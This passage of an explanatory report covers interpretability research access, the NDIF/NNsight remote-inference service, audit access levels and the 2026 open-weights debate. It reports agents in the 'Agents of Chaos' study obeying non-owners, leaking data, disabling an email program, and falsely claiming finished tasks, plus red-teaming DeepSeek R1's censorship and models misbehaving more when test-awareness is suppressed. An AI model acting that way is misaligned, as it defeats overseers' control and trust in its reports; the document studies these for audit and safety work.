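But the argument holds even without sudden jumps, as long as large models do something that small ones do badly or differently. Interpretability research has examples of both. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights mostly failed the lab's questions about what one character could see another doing, so that model had no reliable skill to explain. A researcher who had studied only the smallest model in Yin and Steinhardt's comparison would have missed how much more function-vector heads matter than induction heads in larger ones.

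A model's architecture may matter more than its size, though. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compared three kinds of circuit in six models and found that the design of the attention heads predicted a circuit's shape better than the number of weights did. In models where groups of heads share their keys and values to reduce computation, circuits were concentrated in one or two heads, and removing those heads cleanly disabled the behaviour. In models of similar size where every head has its own keys and values, the circuits were spread out and harder to disable.

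Six models are a small sample, but the result counts against the idea that large models must be too tangled to study. It doesn't make small models good substitutes, because differences in design could mislead researchers as much as differences in size. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) notes that companies train models for commercial or research purposes, so the available ones aren't a representative sample of possible models. A finding that holds in all of them might still fail in the next. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) says it is uncertain whether techniques developed on smaller models transfer to the most advanced systems. Researchers can find out only by testing the techniques on those systems.

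### What each kind of access permits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Casper, Ezell and colleagues, is the most detailed defence of the claim about outputs. Bau is one of its 21 authors, but he contributed only general feedback and guidance. The paper is about audits, or structured tests of an AI system for risks, done by people outside the company. As far as the public knew in January 2024, outside auditors of the leading models had been able to do little more than send inputs and read outputs.

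Casper and colleagues distinguish five kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only give the model inputs and see its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, often the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access covers everything in the model, including the weights. With "de facto" white-box access, an auditor can run any analysis on the model but can't copy it. "Outside-the-box" access means information about how the company built and uses the system, such as its training data, code and internal test results. The table lists the main techniques that each kind allows.

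| Technique | Black-box | Grey-box | De facto white-box | White-box | Outside-the-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run test questions and hand-written attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Use word probabilities to search for failures | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Use gradients to search for failures | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Study activations and mechanisms | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
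| Train the model further to reveal hidden abilities | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Copy the weights | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Examine training data and methods | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The table's two white-box columns differ only in whether the auditor can copy the weights, which supports the lab's proposal. If the table is right, an auditor can use the same analytical techniques while the weights stay on the company's machines. Casper and colleagues admit that building a service that allows this is an unsolved research problem, because some of the information an auditor asks for could be enough to reconstruct the weights.

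The lab's basic objection to black-box tests is that a finite number of questions can reveal a failure but can't rule one out. A company that knows the questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't solve this, because language models' explanations often don't match how they reached their decisions. And if a service filters inputs and outputs, an outsider can't tell whether a safe answer came from the model or the filter.

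They illustrate what internals could add with the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its user's opinions. An auditor might worry that a chatbot answers differently after a user mentions being conservative or liberal. An auditor with black-box access can only compare examples, but one with white-box access can train a classifier on the model's activations to guess the user's politics. If the classifier fails, that is stronger evidence that the model won't tailor its answers this way.

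The classifier in the example wouldn't show whether the model flatters users based on their politics. A model that has just processed the words "I'm a conservative" will almost certainly have activations that reflect them, or it couldn't follow the conversation, so the classifier would succeed either way. To find out whether the model uses the information to flatter anyone, an auditor would have to change those activations and see whether the answers change, which is the kind of experiment the lab specializes in. This experiment still requires white-box access, but it is harder than the one in the example.

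*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), by another group, argues that an informative audit requires at least black-box access. It adds that this access works on any system regardless of design, carries less risk than deeper access, and produces results that faithfully reflect how the system would behave in use. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more. Its position is compatible with that of Casper and colleagues, who also treat black-box testing as useful and ask for more access when the stakes call for closer scrutiny.

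### What an open model revealed about DeepSeek

The lab's audits show what outsiders can learn when a company releases a model. On 31 January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, Rager and Bau (2025) published *Auditing AI Bias*. Users had noticed that the model declined to discuss the 1989 protests in Tiananmen Square. Rager and Bau got it to produce a detailed account of the protests and the army's response by influencing its written reasoning. So the model had learned about the events but left that information out of its ordinary answers.

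They also got the model to list subjects that it should avoid. The list in English included specific subjects, such as the 1989 protests, the Falun Gong movement and independence for Tibet and Taiwan. The list in Chinese was more general and consisted of misconduct by the Chinese government and the Communist Party. Rager and Bau warned that they didn't yet understand how such lists relate to the model's behavior. They praised DeepSeek for making the audit possible, and noted that none of the other leading reasoning models was nearly as transparent.

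*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a systematic search. A program collects topics that a model might refuse to discuss, checks each one separately with ordinary requests, and uses the confirmed refusals to look for more. The separate check matters because the search itself could introduce ideas into the model's output.

The researchers first tested the program on Tulu 3, a model whose safety training data is public, so they knew the right answers. It found 30 of 36 topics according to the paper's table, or 31 according to its abstract. Asking the model to list its forbidden topics found 28 with fewer prompts, so the new method added little on this model. It helped much more on a 70-billion-weight version of DeepSeek R1, where it found refusals that direct questions had not revealed, on human rights, Taiwan, the Chinese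 political system and other subjects sensitive to the Communist Party. DeepSeek had made this version by further training Llama 3.3, which discussed the same subjects.

The refusals often followed an empty chain of thought, in which the model's reasoning ended as soon as it began. This pattern accompanied 96% of refusals in a sample of 300 responses, which made it a useful warning sign, but there was little evidence that it caused most of them. It also preceded many harmless short answers, and when the team forced an empty chain of thought on 100 harmless questions, the model refused only three.

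The most practical finding concerned Perplexity, an AI search company that had retrained DeepSeek's model to remove its censorship. Perplexity had found no censorship on a fixed set of test questions, and Rager and colleagues also found none when they ran the model at full precision. But a compressed version, which stores each weight in 8 bits to save memory, refused to discuss ten groups of topics that the full version discussed. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's public service was running the compressed version, and Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. A public service can therefore behave differently from the published weights that researchers test.

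These audits only partly support the lab's case. They are a strong argument for more than the usual black-box access, but a weaker one for access to activations. Rager and Bau compare their work to opening a car's bonnet, but they found the withheld knowledge and the list of topics by working with the model's text, not its activations or weights. The search still needs more control than an ordinary chat window gives. In 2025 Anthropic offered that control to outside programmers, while OpenAI, Google and xAI did not.

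*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), a separate audit, found something similar in the text DeepSeek R1 wrote. It compared the model's chain of thought with its final answers on 99 frequently censored topics. In nearly every case, the chain of thought contained more of the relevant keywords.

The search also doesn't reveal why a model refuses. DeepSeek may have trained it to avoid a topic, or the model may have generalized from other examples. Rager and colleagues say that distinguishing the two would require the training data, which neither published weights nor a service like NDIF provides.

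### Couldn't the companies look for themselves?

A closed model may still be studied from the inside by the company that built it. The leading companies employ some of the field's best interpretability researchers and give them access that no outsider has. Anthropic built an internal system, Garçon, for inspecting its large models remotely, and now uses tools that read activations in some of its production monitoring. In one of the best examples in the 2025 submission, researchers at Google DeepMind, including McGrath, extracted new ideas about chess from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.

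But outsiders can't check this work. When Zhang and Nanda doubted the effect of noise in causal tracing, they could repeat the experiment on GPT-2 XL because anyone can download the model. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat an experiment on Claude's activations unless Anthropic allows it. Casper and colleagues add that companies have reasons not to invite scrutiny, since an audit might expose weak performance or poor risk management and lead to bad publicity or lawsuits.

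A company with closed models also decides which questions about them get studied. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic shifted their focus away from full explanations in December 2025 and December 2026 respectively. That may well have been the right choice for companies with safety problems to solve soon, but no university group could take over the work on their closed models.

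The Perplexity case is the lab's best evidence that companies miss problems. Perplexity had tested for exactly this kind of censorship and still ran a service that showed it. But it had adapted someone else's model, so the case is weaker evidence about developers with large safety teams.

### What behaviour alone can show

The lab's best-known 2026 work on AI agents, *Agents of Chaos*, tested how agents behave without looking inside their models. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues set up six agents, which are language models connected to tools so that they can act as well as write. Each had its own virtual machine, long-term memory, access to a group chat and the ability to run commands, and the team encouraged the agents to set up email accounts. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two on Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty researchers worked with the agents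 and tried to make them misbehave.

The team describes eleven failures. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information and ran up uncontrolled computing costs. In one case, an agent had no tool for deleting an email it was supposed to keep confidential, so it disabled its whole email program without properly checking that the information was gone. The paper also describes five cases in which the agents didn't fail, including one where an agent refused to help forge an email.

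Shapira and colleagues point out that a single concrete example is often enough to prove a weakness, and that open-ended attacks are a good way to find problems nobody thought to test for. This complicates part of Bau's argument. He wants access to internals mainly because of unforeseen problems, but his own team found several without it, as readily in a closed model as in an open one. Many of the failures also came from combining a model with memory, tools and several people giving orders, so the model's activations alone might not have revealed them.

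But the team couldn't explain the failures from this study, and it explicitly makes no claims about the models' inner representations. Several agents reported that they had finished a task when they hadn't. The model's activations may or may not have contained the information that the task had failed. Better tools for checking results would help if that information was missing, but might do nothing if it was there and the model reported success anyway. A researcher with enough computing power could look for the answer in the activations of the agents running on Kimi K2.5, but only Anthropic could do so for the two running on Claude.

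## How can outsiders run experiments inside a model they do not hold?

NDIF keeps large models, all of them open-weight, loaded on shared machines. Researchers send it short programs that read or change a model's activations as the model runs.

The main obstacle to running the largest ones on one's own hardware is memory. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, the 530-billion-weight model mentioned earlier takes up

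$$530 \times 10^9 \times 2\ \text{bytes} = 1.06 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bytes}$$

The model's weights alone take up just over a terabyte of memory. The graphics processors (GPUs) in a well-equipped university lab hold about 80 gigabytes each, so storing the weights would take fourteen of them. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues estimate that such a lab can study models with up to 70 billion weights. For larger models, researchers have to split the model across several machines and fit their experiment into the code that splits it. Another group that wants to repeat the experiment has to rebuild the same set-up.

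### Three neurons and one word

The paper's worked example uses the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which fits on one GPU, but the same code works on much larger models. The experiment makes the model continue the prompt "The truth is the" with "lie" instead of "truth".

The experiment changes three neurons at the last token, in the MLP of the seventeenth of the model's 32 layers. These neurons are entries in the input vector to the MLP's last matrix, which corresponds to the matrix that ROME edits. ROME's term for this vector is the "key". The experiment changes part of the key and does not change the model's weights.

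Researchers usually make such changes with a hook, a function that PyTorch, the standard software for neural networks, calls whenever the model reaches a chosen part. They write a separate hook for each part and remove it afterwards, and the model has to be in their own machine's memory. In NNsight, the intervention takes three lines:

```
with model.trace("The truth is the", remote=True):
    mlp.input[:, -1, [394, 5490, 8929]] = 10
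    result = model.output.save()
```

The first line supplies the prompt and opens a tracing context, the indented block that contains the experiment. The second line sets three neurons to 10, where `mlp` stands for the MLP's last matrix, `-1` selects the last token, and the three numbers identify the neurons. The third line marks the model's output for saving. The setting `remote=True` sends the experiment to NDIF, and without it the same code runs on the researcher's own machine. A researcher can therefore develop a method on a small model, then run it on a large one with few changes.

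This example only demonstrates the software. Showing that these neurons reverse meanings in general would take more than one prompt and the kind of controls the lab uses in its research papers.

### Getters and setters

In the version of NNsight that the paper describes, Python ran the lines inside the block before the model ran. `mlp.input` therefore returned a placeholder, and each operation on a placeholder added an entry to a list of operations to carry out later. The software could check the sizes of all the vectors in advance, which caught many mistakes before the job was sent.

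The finished list is called the intervention graph. To see how it works, picture the model's own calculation as a graph with two kinds of node. Variable nodes hold values, such as activations, and apply nodes carry out operations, such as multiplying by a matrix. Let $V$ be the model's variable nodes and $A$ its apply nodes, and let $V'$ and $A'$ be the extra nodes that the experiment adds. Two sets of edges connect the experiment to the model:

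$$\mathcal{G} \subseteq V \times A' \qquad\qquad \mathcal{S} \subseteq V' \times A$$

Each edge in $\mathcal{G}$, called a getter, passes a value from the model to one of the experiment's operations. Each edge in $\mathcal{S}$, called a setter, passes a value from the experiment back to one of the model's operations.

In the example, a getter takes the vector that is about to enter the MLP's last matrix. The experiment's operation sets three of the vector's numbers to 10. A setter then passes the altered vector to the matrix multiplication, which runs as usual. A second getter takes the model's final output so that the experiment can save it.

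An edit can't read a value that depends on the value it sets. For example, a researcher can use layer 5 to change layer 20, but not the reverse, because layer 5 has finished by the time layer 20 runs. This rule keeps the combined graph free of loops, so the computer can always run it in order.

### What crosses the network

The researcher's machine downloads an outline of the model, with the names and shapes of its parts but none of its weights. NNsight uses the outline to build the graph, converts the graph to text and sends it to NDIF.

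NDIF's front-end server passes the request to the machines that hold the model. For the largest models, each machine holds only part of the weights, so each receives the whole graph and runs its share. One machine collects and stores the results. The researcher's computer then downloads them and runs the rest of the program, which in this example picks the highest-scoring token and prints it.

NDIF returns only the values that the researcher marked with `.save()`, which keeps downloads manageable because activations can be very large. The 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1 has 126 layers and hidden states of 16,384 numbers, so saving every hidden state for a 1,000-token prompt would produce about 4 gigabytes of data. If the researcher only needs to know how the probability of one answer changed, the experiment can calculate that on NDIF's machines and return a single number.

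Researchers can also put several runs in one request. NDIF's *NNsight AI Agent Guide* includes an activation patching example that takes a hidden state from a prompt about the sport Megan Rapinoe plays and inserts it into the same prompt about Shaquille O'Neal. The hidden state goes from one run to the next without leaving the server, and the researcher waits in the queue only once. This helps with causal tracing, which needed 336 restorations to map one seven-token sentence in GPT-2 XL.

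### One loaded copy, many users

On an ordinary supercomputer, each researcher reserves whole machines and loads a model onto them. Nobody else can use the machines or the model until the reservation ends, even if the GPUs sit idle while the researcher thinks about the results. NDIF instead loads one copy of each model and runs everyone's experiments on it. NDIF's *The Fabric* says that a job can take as little as a fraction of a second, which lets many people share a copy that none of them could afford alone.

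Two earlier systems, Anthropic's Garçon and the open-source project Petals, had similar aims. Petals divides a large model among volunteers' computers, each of which runs a few layers. The table shows how both systems differ from NDIF as the 2025 paper describes it.

| | Supercomputer | Petals | Garçon | NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who loads the model | Each researcher | Volunteers, a few layers each | Each user has a separate copy | The service |
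| Where the experiment's code runs | On the reserved machines | On the researcher's own machine | With the model | With the model |
| Do users share a loaded copy? | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Sharing a model is risky because one person's experiment could spoil another's. If a researcher set three neurons to 10 and the change persisted, the next user would unknowingly study a damaged model. In the 2025 design, additions to the model's calculation lasted for only one run, and users who wanted to change weights worked on a copy. Users also needed permission from the model's developer, obtained through Hugging Face, the site that distributes most open-weight models.

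The graph also offered some protection because it was a list of operations, not a program. Garçon let researchers run any code alongside the model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues considered this unsafe when several users shared one copy of the model, and said this was why each Garçon user needed a separate copy, at considerable expense.

### How much time sharing saves

On a single machine, NNsight is about as fast as its rivals. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared it with TransformerLens, pyvene and Bau's earlier library, baukit, by running activation patching on 32 sentences like the one about John and Mary. On the 8-billion-weight Llama, patching took about a third of a second with every library. TransformerLens was at least two and a half times slower to load each of the three models tested, probably because it first converts their weights to a standard format. It was also nearly three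 times slower to patch GPT-2 XL. They conclude that researchers with their own hardware should choose a library for its features and ease of use, not its speed.

The team then compared local and remote runs on Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion weights. Local loading time grew almost in proportion to model size, while loading time on NDIF was negligible because the service had already loaded the model. Communicating with the server delayed each patching experiment by roughly the same amount for every size of model. Working remotely was faster for models with about 3 billion weights or more.

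The tests used the same kind of hardware for both, and a fixed delay can't make patching itself faster, so the gain presumably comes from skipping the loading. In that case it depends on how many experiments a researcher runs. Suppose loading takes time $L$, each experiment takes $t$, and communication adds $c$ to every remote experiment. For $n$ experiments, remote use is faster when

$$n(t + c) < L + nt, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad n < \frac{L}{c}$$

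If loading took 60 seconds and communication half a second, for instance, a local copy would be faster after 120 experiments. On a busy service, waiting in the queue would increase $c$. So the benchmark is a good reason to use NDIF when someone has only a few experiments to run or switches models often. The speed comparison doesn't matter for models too large to run on the researcher's own machines.

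Petals and NDIF were about equally fast when the team only wanted a model's ordinary output, but NDIF was much faster when the team patched activations. Petals can't run a researcher's code on its servers, so it had to send the hidden states to the researcher's computer to be changed and sent back. NDIF made the change on its own servers and returned only the final score.

The team ran private copies of both systems, each on a single GPU, over a network that carried about 60 megabytes a second. A faster connection would shrink the difference. The test also couldn't show the main attraction of Petals, which lets people without a large cluster pool their hardware to run a model that none of them could run alone.

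### From a list of operations to any code

NNsight has changed a great deal since the paper. In February, NDIF (2025) announced that version 0.4 allowed ordinary conditions and loops inside the tracing context. In June, it released a preview of version 0.5, which let users run any code there and removed the placeholders.

According to NDIF's documentation for a later version of *nnsight*, the software copies the code inside the block and runs it alongside the model in a separate thread, a sequence of instructions that can pause and resume independently. When the code needs a layer's output, its thread pauses until the model has computed it. The model then waits while the code receives the actual numbers, which it can change. This exchange repeats until the run ends.

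A researcher can write an experiment whose later steps depend on earlier results, such as one that changes layer 20 only if a neuron in layer 5 exceeds some value. The code must use layers in the order they run. A block that reads layer 5 and then layer 2 fails because layer 2 has already finished. NDIF's *nnsight*, which accompanied version 0.8.4 in November 2026, still uses this design and describes the contents of the block as ordinary Python.

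This makes NNsight much easier to use, but it also gives NDIF the problem its designers had identified in Garçon. A server that runs arbitrary code, rather than only operations on an approved list, lets users attempt anything its operating system permits, which might include reading files or disrupting another user's run.

NDIF can run users' code separately from the model. In documentation released with its server software in November 2026, NDIF distinguishes trusted requests from untrusted ones. Code from a trusted request runs in the same process as the model and its weights, while code from an untrusted request can run in a new process that the server starts for each request. A process is a running program with its own section of memory, so a crash or a stray change in one shouldn't affect the others.

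The documentation calls this arrangement "process separation, not a security boundary". It should prevent accidents, but operators shouldn't count on it to stop a determined attacker. Not all installations use it. The ready-made version of the server doesn't switch it on, and a server with no login system treats requests as trusted unless they specify otherwise. NDIF intends these defaults for people who run a server for themselves, and tells them to set up logins before anyone else can reach it. The public service requires an account and may use stricter settings.

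The security risk is fairly small for open-weight models. Their weights are already free to download, so an attacker who broke into NDIF could mainly interfere with other people's work or misuse the hardware. A company with secret weights would have much more to lose, because an attacker could steal them.

### What researchers can use now

The service runs on GPUs at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois. Northeastern Global News named NCSA as the hardware partner when the $9 million grant was announced. Northeastern writes the software. The service is free, but users need a US affiliation or a collaborator who has one. Anyone else can run NNsight on their own machines.

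At first, NDIF offered a short list of models. In December 2024 it invited researchers to a pilot of the 405-billion-weight Llama, and in September 2025 it recruited testers for a system that would load other models from Hugging Face on request. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* now advertises loading models on demand, including checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. Researchers need checkpoints to study how a mechanism develops, as Yin and Steinhardt did when they followed attention heads through training.

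Its list of featured models also includes OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and the image generator FLUX.1. In an undated list, NDIF describes the 8- and 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.1 as "hot". It describes the 405-billion-weight Llama and the full DeepSeek R1 as "warm", which apparently means that they take longer to become available. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion weights and is the largest model on either list.

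R1 is bigger than the model the paper uses as an example of what academics can't run, so NDIF has largely solved the size problem it set out to address. But NDIF's models are older than the leading ones. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and the large Llama is six months older. According to Sebastian Raschka's "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?", the leading open-weight model in December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Its weights had been public for only a month. Moonshot's earlier K2 had about a trillion weights, which take up about 50% more memory than R1's at the same precision.

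Loading on demand could narrow this gap if a new model fits on the available GPUs and NNsight can run it. But the featured models are all more than a year old, and one, GPT-J, dates from 2021. Their age doesn't prevent researchers from studying how a model recalls facts or follows examples, but it matters more for studying abilities that only recent models have.

Researchers who don't write code can use Workbench, a website that NDIF opened for public testing in October 2025, to explore even the 405-billion-weight Llama. Another tool, NNterp, applies standard interpretability methods to models of different designs, according to the conference abstract *NDIF*. Researchers therefore don't have to rewrite an experiment when two developers have organized their models differently.

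NDIF counts more than 110 published papers and more than 100 universities and labs that have used it or NNsight. These numbers show that many people find the tools useful, but they don't measure how many needed the shared service. NNsight also runs locally, so the 110 could include a paper on GPT-2 that never used NDIF's machines. A better measure of the service would be the number of studies on models too large for the researchers to run themselves.

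### ARBOR and the European fabric

In February 2025, a month after DeepSeek released R1, Bau's and Wattenberg's labs launched ARBOR (Analysis of Reasoning Behavior through Open Research), a collaboration to study the internals of reasoning models. Bau argues for the project in Northeastern University's *Northeastern professor leads open collaborative project to understand AI reasoning models*, saying that labs waste effort when they separately examine the same basic features of each new model and then publish similar papers. ARBOR's participants instead discuss unfinished work on public message boards that anyone can join. Early topics included deception and how a model checks its own reasoning and backtracks.

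More than 30 people had taken part by the time that article appeared, soon after the launch. NDIF supported the project by hosting two smaller models related to R1, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. DeepSeek had made them by training existing Llama models on R1's output, so a finding about them might not apply to R1 itself. Bau hoped the discussions would lead to published papers. He said open collaboration suited basic questions about a model but needn't replace every private project.

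Europe has a smaller counterpart to NDIF. *eDIF* (2025), by Irma Heithoff and colleagues, describes a pilot of a European Deep Inference Fabric on a GPU cluster at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany. The pilot also uses NNsight, so researchers can move experiments between the two services. Sixteen researchers tried it on models from GPT-2 to the 70-billion-weight relative of R1. The system was stable overall, but some jobs stopped before finishing and activations were slow to download.

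### When the grant ends

The NSF agreement lasts four years from 2024, so NDIF will need new money by about 2028. Unlike a research project, a shared service has a continuing need for staff to run it and newer GPUs as models grow. This is presumably why Bau and colleagues asked the White House for lasting funding instead of another fixed-term grant.

The software doesn't depend on that decision, because Northeastern has published the server's code under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. A university or company with suitable GPUs can run its own NDIF, but groups without them would still need somebody else to pay for the hardware.

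## Would this kind of access be safe, and who has granted it?

A company that opened a closed model through a service like NDIF would take on three new risks. Thieves might copy the weights, competitors might learn how the company built the model, and users might disable the model's safeguards by altering its internals.

### Could someone download the weights?

In a footnote to the 2024 memo, Bau proposes to prevent model theft by limiting downloads. NNsight users usually need to download only small results, so a tight limit needn't hinder them. Bau writes that with such a limit, copying a very large model would require the combined bandwidth of all users for "many months or years", and that a vigilant provider would notice.

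The memo gives no figures, but an invented example can test the claim. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up

$$10^{12} \times 2\ \text{bytes} = 2\ \text{TB} = 2{,}000\ \text{GB}$$

If each user may download 1 GB a day, a single thief needs 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, to take 2,000 GB. A hundred users working together, or one person with a hundred accounts, need only 20 days. Once a service becomes popular, a per-user limit therefore doesn't achieve what Bau promises.

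A daily limit on the data leaving the whole service would slow a thief no matter how many accounts they controlled. For the theft of 2,000 GB to take at least two years, the provider could release at most 2,000 ÷ 730, or about 2.7 GB a day. Split among a hundred users, that is 27 MB each. One hidden state of the 405-billion-weight Llama takes up about 33 kilobytes, so each user could save roughly 800 of them a day. This is ample for causal tracing, where each restoration can return a single probability. It is too little for collecting activations from many thousands of prompts to train a probe at home, so that training would have to happen on the host's machines. Each new user also shrinks everyone else's share, which conflicts with the lab's hope that many people will use the service.

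The thief may not need an exact copy, either. Storing each weight in four bits instead of sixteen shrinks the model to 500 GB and cuts the time needed to steal it from two years to six months. The provider should therefore base the limit on the smallest copy worth stealing.

Blocking users from saving weights wouldn't be enough. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, warn that someone with comprehensive access to activations can approximately work out the weights, because anyone who knows enough of a matrix's inputs and outputs can solve for the matrix. But those outputs contain at least as many numbers as the matrix does, so Bau's remedy, a download limit, slows this method as much as it slows direct copying. On this point it is better than a ban on reading weights.

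A download limit does little to prevent imitation, in which a competitor trains a new model on an existing model's answers. Just 27 MB of text holds more than four million words. However, customers of a closed chatbot can already collect its answers, so opening the internals wouldn't create this problem.

A limit on users' downloads also wouldn't necessarily stop someone who broke into the host's machines, and NDIF doesn't present its own separation of users' code as a defence against attackers. How much risk a new service would add depends on how well the company protects its weights elsewhere. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two leading AI companies, and add that a company can defend its public interface well and still store its weights carelessly. The neutral host Bau suggests would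 be one more place to defend, because the weights would have to leave the company.

### What the interface reveals

Every NNsight user needs an outline of the model's parts, but for a closed model that outline is a trade secret. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and architecture, citing competition and safety.

Bucknall and Trager interviewed twelve AI researchers about the access they needed, and asked some of them whether a service could hide such details. One said the service would inevitably reveal a lot about the architecture, such as the number and sizes of the MLP and attention layers. Another thought a service could produce maps like those from causal tracing without showing anyone the underlying numbers. That might work for a standard method, but inventing a new one would be hard without seeing the numbers.

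Bau and colleagues accept that their proposal would reveal some of this information, since it makes a model's calculations visible to people using the service. A neutral host would protect the data of businesses that adapt the model, but it wouldn't hide the developer's design from researchers.

Confidentiality agreements could keep the design from spreading further. But Bucknall and Trager point out that such agreements might also limit what researchers can publish. This would be a serious problem for the lab, which wants outside access largely so that scientists can check one another's work.

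### Weakening safeguards from the inside

A user who can change activations may be able to weaken the behaviour that safety training produced. Safety testers have good reasons to do this. Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, describes in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) how Anthropic suppressed internal representations linked to recognizing a test in two of its models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and some kinds of misbehaviour then became more common. The result is useful to testers, but it also shows that changing activations can make a model behave worse.

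The lab replies that the provider stays in control because it can monitor what people do, update the model when it learns of a new danger, and cut off access.

It is less clear how the provider would recognize misuse. A chatbot's filters check text for dangerous requests, but an NNsight experiment arrives as code and may return only numbers. A scientist studying why a model refuses a request might send much the same code as a criminal trying to stop it from refusing. The provider could screen any text the altered model writes, but that would also block some legitimate safety tests.

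Bucknall and Trager would give the most sensitive access only to people who have earned trust, and a board independent of the company's own research would decide on each project. They acknowledge that someone would still have to decide who qualifies and what counts as research. Bau writes little about this, and NDIF's current entry requirements, an account and a link to the United States, weren't designed to settle these questions. The lab has a less complete answer to this risk than to the other two.

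### The 2026 dispute over open weights

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American systems. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), its debut prompted American companies to publicly defend open weights together. Their letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), is dated 24 July and urges the US government to avoid "premature restrictions". More than 200 organizations eventually signed it, including Nvidia, Meta and McGrath's company Goodfire.

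OpenAI's signature was a surprise because, two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described the company as opposing open models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google both signed over the following weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only leading lab that declined.

The signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them. Their best argument is that secrecy is also dangerous, because closed models can fail "in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Open weights let many more people look for flaws and build protections, and give defenders models comparable to those attackers use.

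Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July. He opposes a ban on open weights and agrees with much of the letter, but doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He gives the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. A developer that discovered such a danger after releasing the weights couldn't withdraw them. Amodei therefore wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

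The power to withdraw a model has limits too. Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, argues that a company can cut off only its own customers, and that the people Amodei fears were never among them. Krikorian is the technology chief of Mozilla, which signed the letter. The objection is right about abilities that open models already have, because an attacker can use one of those instead, but it doesn't apply to abilities that only a closed model has. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, written in August, puts the best open models about six months behind the closed ones. On that estimate, the power to withdraw a model gives defenders roughly half a year, which may be enough to prepare for some dangers but not for one that takes years to defend against.

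For scientific research, Bau's proposal meets both of the main concerns, because outsiders could look for hidden failures and the company could still withdraw the model. It offers much less to businesses, many of which want open weights so they can run a model on their own machines, keep their data there and avoid depending on one supplier. A hosted model gives them none of this. That may be one reason why neither the letter nor Amodei's reply mentions letting people inspect a model without copying it.

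Even if supporters of open weights convinced everyone, scientists would still need a shared service for a model like Kimi K3, because its 2.8 trillion weights, at two bytes each, would fill seventy 80-gigabyte GPUs.

James Landay of Stanford thinks both sides are asking for too little. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), he says scientists also need the training data and code to learn why a model behaves as it does, and he calls the release of weights alone "open distribution". This criticism applies equally to NDIF.

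### A research service without the internals

Bau's memo credits Bucknall and Trager with the idea of giving researchers structured access, meaning controlled use of a model through an interface. Their study supports part of the case for it, because some of the researchers they interviewed had dropped projects when they couldn't get suitable access to the strongest models. One wanted to study how models keep track of what a variable such as $x$ stands for. GPT-4 had no trouble with this task, but the open models of the time struggled with it, so there was little point in studying how they did it.

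But the service that Bucknall and Trager recommend differs from NDIF. It would show the probabilities behind a model's answers, keep old versions available, allow further training, and offer related models of different sizes, but it would not let researchers read or change activations. They left that out because internals are sensitive and the methods for studying them were still immature. One interviewee said no interpretability technique was ready for the largest models.

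The second reason has weakened since 2023. The lab has run its experiments on a model with 405 billion weights, and Anthropic uses tools that read activations in its monitoring. The sensitivity remains, but Bucknall and Trager mention an approach from the privacy organization OpenMined in which an outsider writes test code using a mock-up of the system and then has it run on the real one. NNsight works similarly, except that its outline shows the real model's structure.

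### Auditors instead of scientists

Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors check AI companies much as accountants check their finances. They describe four levels of assurance. Their cost estimates are rough, and their dates for the two highest levels assume that serious investment begins soon.

| Level | Length | Access to models | Estimated cost | Ready, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
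| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Black-box, with safety filters on or off | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| 2 | Months | Grey-box | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3 | Several years | White-box | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4 | Continuous | White-box, with checks on the hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Only the third level would include thorough interpretability research. At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators still had black-box access only.

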